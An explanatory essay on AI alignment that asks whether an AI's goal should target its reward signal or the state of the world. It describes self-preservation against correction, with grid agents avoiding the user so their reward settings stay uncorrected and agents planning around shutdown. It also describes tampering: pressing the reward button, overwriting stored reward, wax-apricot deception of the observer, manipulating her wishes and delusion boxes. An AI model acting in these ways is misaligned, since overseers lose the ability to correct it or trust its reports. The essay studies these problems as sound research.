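# Proximal Signals and Distal Human States as the Target of an AI's Goal

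## The chain from a person's wish to a machine's reward

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Many such systems learn what people intend only at the end of a chain of causes. A person wants something, looks at what the machine did, judges it and presses a button or a key, and the machine receives a number. Researchers disagree about which link in this chain should be the target of the machine's goal, meaning the thing whose state decides whether the goal counts as achieved. Some links are proximal, or close to the machine, such as a number in its memory, an image from its camera or a keystroke. Others are distal, or further back in the chain, such as the fruit on a plate or the wish of the person who asked for it.

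The choice of target does not affect behaviour as long as all the links in the chain change together. If the button goes down exactly when the person gets what she wants, a machine that pursues button presses and a machine that pursues her wish will do the same things. Their behaviour differs once they can change a link near their own end of the chain without changing the links closer to the person.

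### One apricot and six plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, an online collection of alignment explanations, gives an example in which designers want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI has a video camera pointed at the room, and a human observer presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate.

Suppose the observer is also the person who wants the apricot. The chain starts with her wish. The AI then acts, and the plate ends up with something on it or nothing. Light from the plate reaches her eyes and, on a side branch of the chain, the AI's camera. Her judgement depends on both how the plate looks and what she wants to find there. If she is satisfied, she presses the button, a signal runs down a wire, and software writes a 1 into the AI's memory. If she doesn't press it, the software writes a 0.

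The observer, or evaluator, is the person whose judgement produces the feedback. The reward channel consists of her eyes and judgement, the button, the wire and the software. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward, the number the AI receives, from the intended reward, roughly the number it would receive if the signal reflected what the person wants.

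The chain could start further back than the plate. In a companion article, Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the fruit is a strawberry on a pedestal, and the causes run back to the farm that grew it. The concept "objects which come from strawberry farms" also separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and the designers didn't want to teach the AI that concept either. So a more distal target is not automatically better. The designers have one link in mind, and there are wrong links on both sides of it. The links on the near side tend to fit the labels better, which is a separate difficulty.

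An AI that can do little more than move fruit can get a 1 only in the way its designers intended, but a more capable AI has other ways. The table traces six plans along the chain, assuming that the observer looks at the plate with her own eyes.

| Plan | Real apricot on the plate? | Apricot in the camera image? | Observer satisfied? | Button down? | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Put a real apricot on the plate | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
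| (b) Put a picture of an apricot before the camera | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| (c) Put a wax apricot on the plate that deceives the observer | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| (d) Press the button | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| (e) Overwrite the stored number | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| (f) Persuade the observer to want or accept something else | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Plan (b) earns nothing here because the camera is on a side branch. It would succeed for an AI whose target was the camera image, and it would also earn a 1 if the observer watched the room through the AI's camera. The strawberry article gives a comic example of plan (d), in which the AI builds a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. Adding a second observer with an override button would not solve the problem, since the AI could deceive or bypass her too.

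Plan (f) is the least clear-cut. In the strawberry article, the AI rewrites the observer's brain so that she takes some other object for a strawberry, and hardly anybody would call that a success. But an AI might also persuade her by truthfully mentioning that the apricots in the shop are hard and the plums are ripe, and she might change her mind and press the button for a plum. Whether this serves her wish or replaces it depends on whether the goal refers to her wish before the conversation or after it.

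### Learning from a reward

The button scene is a small case of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, defines the subject as learning how to map situations to actions to maximise a numerical reward signal. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to try actions and find out which bring reward. An action can affect later rewards as well as the next one. Gureckis Lab's *Intro to RL*, a course text, compares the reward to a grade. A student who sees only her grade learns how well she did, but not how to answer the question.

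The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t, and the agent takes an action A_t and receives a reward R_t. The next state depends only on S_t and A_t. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum R_1 + R_2 + … + R_m over an episode of m steps. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent pushes diamonds and rocks on a grid, and R_t is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the apricot scene, R_t is 1 if the button goes down at step t and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts button presses and has no term for apricots.

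In their lecture slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number can adequately represent a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter that sets up the framework, they always treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This assumption is easy to accept for a simulated board game. But in the room with the plate, the button and the memory are parts of the physical world, and calling them external does not put them out of the agent's reach. The assumption fails in plans (d) and (e). Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors drop it and model agents that can interfere with the reward channel, which they call reward tampering.

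### Three things people mean by an AI's goal

"The AI's goal" can mean three different things, and arguments about targets go wrong when people use the phrase in different senses. The training objective is the quantity the learning algorithm computes on, here the stored number. The learned goal is whatever the trained system represents and plans towards when it acts. The intended goal is what the designers meant, here an apricot on the plate.

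What the designers meant, the stored number and the trained system's goal can all differ. Suppose that every apricot in training was small, round and orange, and that the system learned to steer towards small orange spheres. In a room with a tangerine, it may put the tangerine on the plate. The observer then doesn't press the button, and the number stays at 0. The system has failed to do what its designers meant, and it isn't pursuing the stored number either.

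The gap between the intended goal and the training objective is the more familiar one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists it among the field's basic unsolved problems. Its example is a language model trained to predict the next word when its developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful information. Researchers often call closing this gap outer alignment, and making the learned goal match the training objective inner alignment. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state that their analysis of tampering concerns only outer alignment. A demonstration that pressing the button would maximise the training objective is not in itself evidence that a system trained on the button will want to press it. Good behaviour in training does not settle what the system has learned to pursue either. If plan (a) was the only plan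 available at the time, an AI that pursues apricots would have behaved the same as one that pursues button presses.

The learned goal is also the hardest of the three to pin down. A designer can read the training objective in her code and ask her colleagues what they meant, but a trained network comes with no such record of its goal. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) offers a taxonomy of the goals that AIs might end up with and tries to quantify his uncertainty between them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that a measurement of goal-directedness depends on the formal model the researcher has chosen for the agent, and that what it means for an agent to intend to eat cheese is "up for negotiation". If they are right, the question of what a system wants may sometimes have no single answer. That would not affect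 the other two senses, because the stored number would still be a 1 or a 0 and the designers would still have meant an apricot.

### Causal influence diagrams

Much of the argument about targets depends on what an AI with a given target would have reason to interfere with. Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the causal influence diagram to answer this question. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines the diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's actions, utility nodes for its payoffs, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may causally affect the second. An arrow into a decision is drawn dotted and means that the agent has that information when it decides. *The Impossibility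 of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses these diagrams as the basis for its formal treatment of how to get an AI to report what it knows.

For the apricot scene, with a single action and the stored number as the payoff, the designers might draw this:

```
earlier camera image ···> ACTION
ACTION --> plate --> judgement --> button --> STORED NUMBER
wish --> judgement
plate --> later camera image
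```

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest version of the rule for reading this chain. An agent can have an incentive to control an event only if the event lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from the agent's action to its payoff. The agent must therefore be able to affect the event, and the event must affect the payoff. In the paper's example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. She can have an incentive to influence attendance, because her decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. She can't have an incentive to influence student illness, because her decision has no effect on who falls ill, even though illness also affects the results.

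In the apricot diagram, the plate, the judgement and the button all lie on a path from the action to the stored number. The later camera image does not, because no arrow leads from it to the number. The AI can change the image but gains nothing by doing so. The wish affects the number through the judgement, but it is not on such a path either, because no arrow leads from the action to the wish.

A designer who has thought only of plans (a) and (c) would draw that diagram. Plan (d) needs another arrow from the action straight to the button, plan (e) an arrow from the action to the stored number, and plan (f) an arrow from the action to the wish or to the judgement. With the arrow from action to wish, there is a directed path from the action through the wish, the judgement and the button to the payoff, so the AI can have a reason to change what the person wants.

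If the payoff moves from the stored number to the plate, the AI scores only if a real apricot is there. In this one-action picture, the button, the stored number and the wish are then no longer on any path to the payoff, even with all the extra arrows in place. Choosing a target means choosing which node carries the payoff, and the choice doesn't always get safer as the payoff moves back along the chain. If the payoff is that the person has what she wants, it depends on both the plate and the wish, and an arrow from action to wish makes plan (f) attractive again.

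When an AI acts over several steps, what it sees now informs what it does next. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that if an event can affect the payoff only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that event is to make it more informative about something else. An AI whose payoff depends on the plate could therefore have reason to wipe the camera lens, but it would have no such reason to hold a picture in front of it.

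Carey and colleagues define a control incentive formally. Let U be the payoff, X some event, and X_d the value X would have taken under an alternative action d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some d for which the expected value of U would change if X took the value X_d while the agent's actual action stayed the same. Take the diagram as first drawn and an AI that puts a real apricot on the plate, and let d be doing nothing. Under d the button would have stayed up, and the number would have been 0 instead of 1. So the AI has a control incentive on the button, even though it is doing exactly what the designers hoped. The rule does not distinguish an AI that gets the button pressed by honest work from one that presses it itself. To tell them apart, one has to look at which arrows lead into the button.

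A path on the diagram doesn't establish an incentive, because an arrow means only that one event may depend on another. The diagram may have an arrow from the action to the wish even if the observer is so set on apricots that nothing the AI could do would change her mind. In plan (e), if the AI can freely overwrite the stored number, the button still lies on a path to the payoff, but an optimal policy no longer needs it, so by the definition there is no control incentive on the button. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state the general limit that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between incentive and intention. An incentive exists when the best policies would gain from controlling an event, while intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Intention also requires a directed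 path.

Even the exclusions hold only under certain conditions. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a later essay by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, acknowledges that how to quantify an agent's degree of influence is still an open question. It also describes a case where the single-agent rule misleads. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting reward. The actor seeks only good scores, and on the diagram it has no incentive to control the state of the world. But it behaves as if it had one, because the critic's scores adapt to what brings reward.

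The other condition is that the designer's diagram includes every arrow. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of Super Mario, where a particular sequence of ordinary moves makes the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward without completing the game. A diagram based on the game's rules would omit this path from the player's moves to the reward.

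## The reward signal itself as the goal

The most direct approach is to make the reward signal itself the AI's goal. The AI maximises the number it receives, and its designers make sure that only good work can raise that number. In the apricot example, they would let the AI pursue the stored 1 but keep the button, the wire and the memory out of its reach.

### The case for the signal

A number in memory is easy to measure, and a learning algorithm can use it at every step. The designers don't need a theory of human values or a definition of an apricot that a program could apply to the world. They only need a device whose output goes up when things go well. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the field's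 dogmas, but also credits it with an important role in the field's development.

The best argument for making the reward signal the goal is its track record. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists programs that learned from reward to equal or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II. A recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, written by people over many years, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

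Silver and Sutton also argue that the usual alternative, tuning language models on people's ratings of their answers, limits what an AI can achieve. An expert judges health advice or a cake recipe before anybody has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, so the agent gets no credit for a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens afterwards, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming. People can still supply these rewards. Someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty, which should improve the recipes more than the expert's opinion would.

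This is a good argument for connecting the signal to consequences. The cake causes the eater's report and the heart causes the reading, so these signals carry information from further back in the causal chain than a prejudgement does. But the agent's target is still the report or the reading.

To steer such agents, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on her heart rate, sleep and step count. She would occasionally report how satisfied she is, and her feedback would adjust the network. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, they argue, people would show concern, and the reward function would change before the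 paperclips had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", as there is none when people set goals for each other. They don't discuss an agent that interferes with the heart-rate monitor or the satisfaction reports.

The track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier successes came from simulators with clear rewards, and that the agents of that era did not progress from closed problems to open-ended ones. A chess program has no move that changes how the software counts a win. Its success shows that a signal works well as a goal when the AI cannot tamper with the channel that delivers it, but an AI could tamper with a heart-rate monitor on someone's wrist.

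*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain how the two-level process would work. A longer reply on the AI Alignment Forum, *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tries to fill in the details and argues that the plan would fail. Its author, who works full-time on aligning agents of this kind, agrees with Silver and Sutton that they are coming. He imagines two buttons marked "good" and "bad" that tune the weights on a hundred measured quantities, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of Facebook likes. Each setting of the weights is a possible reward function. A clever way of choosing among them doesn't help if every one would lead a capable enough agent to do something terrible, such as forcing the user into endless cardio training to improve her fitness readings.

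That argument depends on the premise that every setting is bad, which the author supports with examples but does not prove. Silver and Sutton could reply that the user would notice the trouble and correct it. The author answers that correction works only up to a certain level of capability. Developers today watch for bad behaviour, edit the reward and try again, and the author expects this to keep working for a while. But an agent that is good at planning will plan around being edited or switched off, as it would any other obstacle. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent that maximises a signal has reason to resist a change to the rule that produces it.

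### Two kinds of reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues built a formal model of this question in a 2019 paper, revised in 2021. Their model centres on the implemented reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a number. This is usually a program on a nearby computer. If S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_t is the rule's settings at that step, the observed reward is R(S_t; Θ_t). The intended reward is R(S_t; Θ_*), where Θ_* is the settings the user wants.

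Reward function tampering is interference with the rule that determines an agent's reward. A user who deploys an agent assumes, perhaps without thinking about it, that certain conditions will hold and that the implemented rule will therefore match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically she assumes that the agent won't alter the program or meddle with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the rule by making one of these conditions fail. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that gives every outcome the maximum reward.

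Input tampering falsifies the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function itself. A designer expects some relationship between what is happening in the world and the function's inputs. The relationship can vary a little, for instance when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designer had in mind. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

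In the apricot scene, an AI that follows plan (e) overwrites the stored number. This tampers with the rule's output, which Everitt and colleagues count as reward function tampering. An AI that follows plan (d) presses the button itself. This is input tampering, because the software is unchanged but receives a press that no apricot caused.

An agent can also earn reward without doing the job and without either kind of tampering. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent earned points by driving in circles instead of following the race course. It changed neither the scoring rule nor the information the rule received, but the rule gave points for the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues treat such mistakes in the scoring rule as a separate problem, which would remain even if tampering were impossible.

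Both definitions also refer to what the user or designer had in mind, so the physics alone can't show whether an agent is tampering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this for their own example. In a plain Markov decision process, a tile that changes the reward rule is like any other, and it counts as part of the reward function only because somebody interprets it that way.

### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

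Their example extends the grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward now depends on two settings, one for each kind of object:

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either −1 or +1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent stands on that tile, the setting flips. The user also has a tile. When the agent visits her, she corrects both settings to what she wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start the settings are reversed, so the implemented function rewards rocks. The user assumes that the agent won't walk around her or step on the setting tiles.

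Suppose the agent can get one diamond and one rock into the goal area. The table shows the reward per time step for three plans once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Observed reward | Reward by the initial settings | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, push in the rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user, push in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond setting, push in both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

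A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of the rewards it will actually observe, so it compares the figures in the observed column. It steps once on the diamond tile, which changes a setting from −1 to +1. It then avoids both setting tiles and the user, because going to any of them would lower a setting. With both settings at +1, every object in the goal area adds to the reward, so the agent collects both rocks and diamonds. The user gets a diamond, which she wanted, and a rock, which cancels out the diamond's value to her.

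The agent tampers with the settings because the settings in force at the time determine each future state's score. In an influence diagram, a path runs from the action through the later settings to the later rewards without passing through any rocks or diamonds. The user, however, cares about where the objects end up and hardly at all about the settings. One exception, which offers little reassurance, is that the agent has no reason to tamper if the implemented function already gives every state the maximum reward.

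The agent in this example does not need to be clever, because the grid has only a few tiles and the plan takes a handful of steps. Intelligence matters in real-world cases, where the agent has to discover that a sequence of ordinary actions reaches the reward program.

### Judging the future by today's rule

One possible repair is for the agent to score all future states by the settings it has now, as in the column for the initial settings. Flipping the diamond tile would then gain it nothing, because the diamond it pushed in afterward would still count as −1.

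Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran into the problem while designing programs that can rewrite themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may alter any of its code if it first proves the alteration useful. Schmidhuber (2005) specifies that the proof must use a given, formal utility function. Because the program could also rewrite its own reward rule, he proposed that it evaluate simulated futures with its current rule. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over the future steps t, with the settings frozen at their present value, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t).

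Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agents (2011) are closely related. Such an agent has a function that assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations, and it picks the action whose predicted histories score best. Because the agent doesn't depend on a reward from outside, it would gain nothing by seizing the source of one. The Alignment Forum reply makes a related point with a human comparison. A person can understand how an addictive drug works and still not want it, because she judges the plan of taking it by her present values, not the ones she would have afterwards. On this view, an agent trained with a reward button may want the button pressed, and may even seize it, without wanting to break open the wall and short the wire behind it. If it did short the wire once, it would learn to want to do so again. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces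 such agents.

A standard agent aims to receive a high reward signal, while the repaired agent aims at futures that its current rule scores highly, whether or not it ever receives a high signal. A designer who wants to make the signal safe as a goal therefore starts by replacing the future signal with a different goal.

### Protecting a wrong goal, or accepting correction

The agent at step k judges the future by the settings at step k, but at step k+1 it will act on whatever settings it has then. Everitt and colleagues point out that this can make its behaviour inconsistent over time. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while, then meet the user and spend the next few steps pushing them out again to make room for diamonds. The outcome depends on whether the agent takes possible changes in its settings into account when it plans.

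Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid judges outcomes by its current reward function and predicts how its later self will act if that function changes. It predicts that visiting the user will lead its later self to pursue diamonds, which are worth −1 under the current function. It therefore avoids her, leaves the tiles that set the reward function alone, and gathers rocks for the rest of the episode. Judging outcomes by the current function removes the agent's incentive to rewrite that function, but gives it an incentive to stop anyone else from doing so. This illustrates Steve Omohundro's argument (2008) that agents will want to preserve their goals. The same mechanism underlies the worry that a capable agent will plan around its developers' corrections.

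An agent can also ignore the change by planning as if it will choose all its later actions by its current settings, even though it won't. Visiting the user or stepping on a setting tile then makes no difference to any plan it evaluates. In Everitt and colleagues' layout, the user stands next to the agent's starting tile, on the direct route to the objects. The agent sets out to fetch rocks, passes her because going around would waste time, has its settings corrected, and gathers diamonds as intended.

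Both agents maximise the same sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), but they predict different future states S_t. The agent that anticipates changes to its goal predicts the states that its later selves will bring about with their own settings. The agent that ignores those changes predicts the states that would follow if every later action served Θ_k.

The second agent's good behaviour is partly luck, since it doesn't seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, away from any rock, it would have no reason to walk over to her and would go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues prove only that it has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function. It won't avoid the user, but it also won't try to find out what she wants, or do anything if an accident corrupts its settings. They conclude that the choice depends on which matters more, protecting the rule from accidents or letting the user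 change it.

Silver and Sutton's plan relies on the user's feedback adjusting the reward function while the agent is at work, so letting her change it has to come first. Their sketch doesn't settle whether the agent would anticipate these changes or ignore them. The choice of algorithm may decide this, even if nobody makes that choice deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, may naturally anticipate their later changes. Q-learning, which values an action on the assumption that the best available choice will follow, may naturally ignore them. However, an agent that ignores such changes optimises for a hypothetical future in which its goal never changes, and this may constrain how designers can train it.

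Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had raised the same difficulty for AIs that learn their values during development. Such an AI may have a motive to steer its learning towards values that suit it, and he too gave an example of an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues' results hold only if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. Each assumption corresponds to arrows missing from the influence diagram, and each can fail in important ways.

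| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Other people can read the function and treat the agent accordingly |
| Uninformative | The function says nothing about how the world will change | The user's reaction to a changed function reveals something useful |
| State-based | The reward at a given time depends on the state then, not on the settings then | The function gives points for the settings themselves |

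The first failure is probably the most realistic. If other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. Something similar could happen in the apricot scene if the observer could see the AI's current reward rule on a screen and gave the AI more freedom whenever the screen showed that it was after apricots. The AI would then have a reason to influence the rule that was unrelated to rewarding itself. Freezing the present rule for scoring wouldn't remove this reason, since the extra freedom would also be useful by the present rule.

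An informative reward function is a problem only for the agent that anticipates its later changes, because that agent might alter its settings to learn from the user's response. The indifferent agent plans as if its later selves will never look at the later settings, so it expects to learn nothing by altering them. It needs only the private and state-based assumptions.

As for the state-based assumption, if the rule on the grid gave an extra point whenever the diamond setting was +1, an agent judging the future by its present rule would flip the tile, because that rule rewards the flip. Designers can avoid writing such a rule by hand, but it is harder to be sure that a learned reward function doesn't contain one.

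Everitt and colleagues accept that in many contexts the assumptions won't hold completely. They think these assumptions would be easy to miss without drawing the diagram, and offer them as a checklist for judging each case.

### Feeding the rule false information

Even if all three assumptions hold, the agent can leave its reward function unchanged and feed it false observations. Everitt and colleagues show this on a second grid, where the agent and the reward function both see only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, and the fakes follow the agent wherever it goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens.

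The agent visits the fake-diamond tile four times, until every visible tile appears to hold a diamond, and then walks to the goal area. It stops at four because a fifth visit would clear the view again. Its reward function is intact and works as the designer wrote it. Freezing the current settings makes no difference, because they also score a picture of four diamonds as four diamonds.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave this problem its most general form with the delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before it receives them. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but part of each action is a program for the box to run, so the agent can make it show anything. Ring and Orseau use versions of AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no computer could run, so they can ask what the best possible strategy would be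 without considering the agent's limitations.

Their reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to always show a reward of 1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes it would get full reward whenever there is no box. So it uses the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 switches by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. An agent that earns more without the box may switch later, but as long as it expects less than the maximum reward that way, enough evidence that the box exists will make it switch.

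Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets no reward signal, and it uses the box too. Its goal is fixed and defined as a test on its observations, and it values reaching that goal half as much for each step of delay. If three observations chosen through the box would pass the test, and passing it without the box would take ten steps, the agent uses the box once it gives the box a probability above 2^(3−10), which is less than one per cent. This agent already has what the first repair was meant to provide, because its goal never changes and it has no reward function to tamper with. Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not be prevented from using the box either.

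Only the knowledge-seeking agent in their comparison avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from a box that shows only what the agent told it to show. An agent that tries to predict its inputs instead programs the box to output something predictable.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that a deluded agent is harmless. In a further model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they consider, the agent can become only one other thing, a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of 0, and the original agent can see what is really going on while its box supplies the reward. It already gets a full reward at every step, and only a change to its code could end this. The optimal agent therefore behaves exactly like one whose sole purpose is survival. Ring and Orseau present this special case as an argument, not a theorem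 about all reward-maximising agents. But the conclusion does seem to carry over to more complicated cases, since an agent that has captured its reward can still lose it and may act to keep it.

The wiki entry *Delusion Box* says Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. In 2020, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* described AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as a known limitation. That paper presents BoMAI, a learner designed to stay unambitious, but its algorithm, like AIXI's, is intractable.

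When the agent and the reward function share the same sensors, the agent has some reason not to falsify them, because it needs accurate information to act. The car with the faulty GPS, for example, might still need to know where it is. If the reward function has its own sensors, which looks like a sensible precaution, this restraint disappears, because the agent can falsify those sensors without affecting its own.

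The other qualification is that a reward function can depend on more than the latest picture. Everitt and colleagues consider functions of the whole history, including the agent's actions. Such a function can withhold reward if the agent walked to the fake-diamond tile. On their second grid, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step to the right and stops, which is the best way to gather the diamond. They prove that a function like this exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. They admit that a designer who already knew that policy would usually do better to program it directly. The hard part is writing a function that rewards success when the designer doesn't know in advance how the agent will achieve it. They think a more practical option may be to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, but that is already a step towards giving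 the agent a goal about the world.

### Guarding the channel

Instead of removing the agent's reasons to tamper with its reward signal, designers could make tampering impossible. The rules of a simulated game usually prevent tampering, but outside a simulator, designers have to build the barrier.

Different barriers stop different plans. If the designers encrypted the messages between the button and the memory, the AI could no longer forge a press on the wire. But a little robot pressing the button would still produce a valid message, and so would an observer deceived by a wax apricot. Locking the button and the memory in a separate room would stop the robot and prevent the AI from overwriting the stored number. It wouldn't stop the wax apricot, because the AI has to be able to put things on the plate and the observer has to look at them. However well the designers protect the rest of the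 channel, it has to start somewhere that the AI can affect, or the reward couldn't depend on the AI's work.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation and encryption to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most such defences. They have not proved this, and some channels may be small and simple enough to defend, perhaps including a program that checks formal proofs. But they also point out that any non-trivial real-world task needs a highly complex mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it, and each added part gives the agent another place to interfere. By contrast, an agent with no reason to tamper stays safe in this respect however capable it becomes, as long as the assumptions about its design hold.

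The more grounded a reward signal is, in Silver and Sutton's sense, the harder it is to isolate from the agent, which is a problem for the strongest part of the case for signals. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the world itself because these carry information that an expert's prejudgement lacks. But such rewards come from wristbands, exam boards, sales figures and people's reports about how they feel, in settings where the agent is supposed to act. A health assistant must be able to influence its user's heart rate to be useful, and it is hard to see how to allow that while preventing it from influencing the reading by other means.

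Short horizons are another kind of defence, because an agent that counts only the reward in the next few minutes has little to gain from a plan that takes weeks, such as quietly acquiring the resources to take over its own reward channel. The Alignment Forum reply grants that rewarding a fitness assistant only for the next hour might reduce its motive to seize control of the user's life. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent whose episode ended after two or three steps would not have time to reach the setting tiles and benefit from them.

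But a short horizon does not prevent tampering that is quick and easy. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent counts rewards over a fixed number of future steps, and the condition for using the delusion box does not depend on that number. An agent that can set its input to 1 right away will do so whether it looks ahead a hundred steps or one. So short horizons help most when combined with isolation, which makes tampering slow, and it is again a question whether isolation holds as agents improve.

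They also have a drawback that advocates of grounded rewards will be reluctant to accept. Silver and Sutton hope for agents that pursue goals over months or years and take short-term losses for later success. The essay's author thinks they are right that highly capable AI will probably need long-term goals, though he isn't happy about it. He contrasts their enthusiasm for strategies that humans don't understand with MONA, a training method from Silver's colleagues at DeepMind that is meant to prevent such strategies. He considers MONA too limiting.

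## The state of the outside world as the goal

Isolation, encryption and short horizons leave the reward signal as the agent's goal and try to keep the agent from getting it in the wrong way. Designers could change the goal instead. If they want an apricot on the plate, they could try to build an AI whose goal is for an apricot to be on the plate. Such an AI could still press the button or overwrite the stored number, but that wouldn't bring it any closer to its goal.

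### The environmental-goals problem

An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world outside the agent, not about the agent's percepts. Percepts are the images and rewards that reach the agent. In his Arbital article on environmental goals, Yudkowsky traces every way an agent could fake the apricot in his example to the same mismatch. People want a result in the world, but standard machine learning trains an agent on its percepts, and several causes can produce the same percept. He therefore concludes that a reward button will not keep working as agents improve.

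*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes goals about the state of the outside world as one of its eight topics. It gives the example of training a system to put food in a room. People place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or someone presses a button whenever there is food. Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Making this object produces the same readings and the same button press as bringing a sandwich, so the training data can't distinguish the two.

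Better sensors would make the deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt this would work against highly capable systems. They also reject any long-term solution that depends on the system not thinking of a particular strategy. They want a system that would give the plan "fool all sensors at once" a low score even if it knew how to carry it out. They attribute the whole problem of AIs seizing the reward mechanism to a failure to specify suitable environmental goals.

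### Scoring the model of the world

Ideally, the agent's score would depend on the actual state of the world. No agent can compute such a score, because it has only a history of its own actions and observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed a substitute in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose what it observes. Hibbard's agent infers a model of its environment from its history and computes its utility, the score it tries to maximise, from that model.

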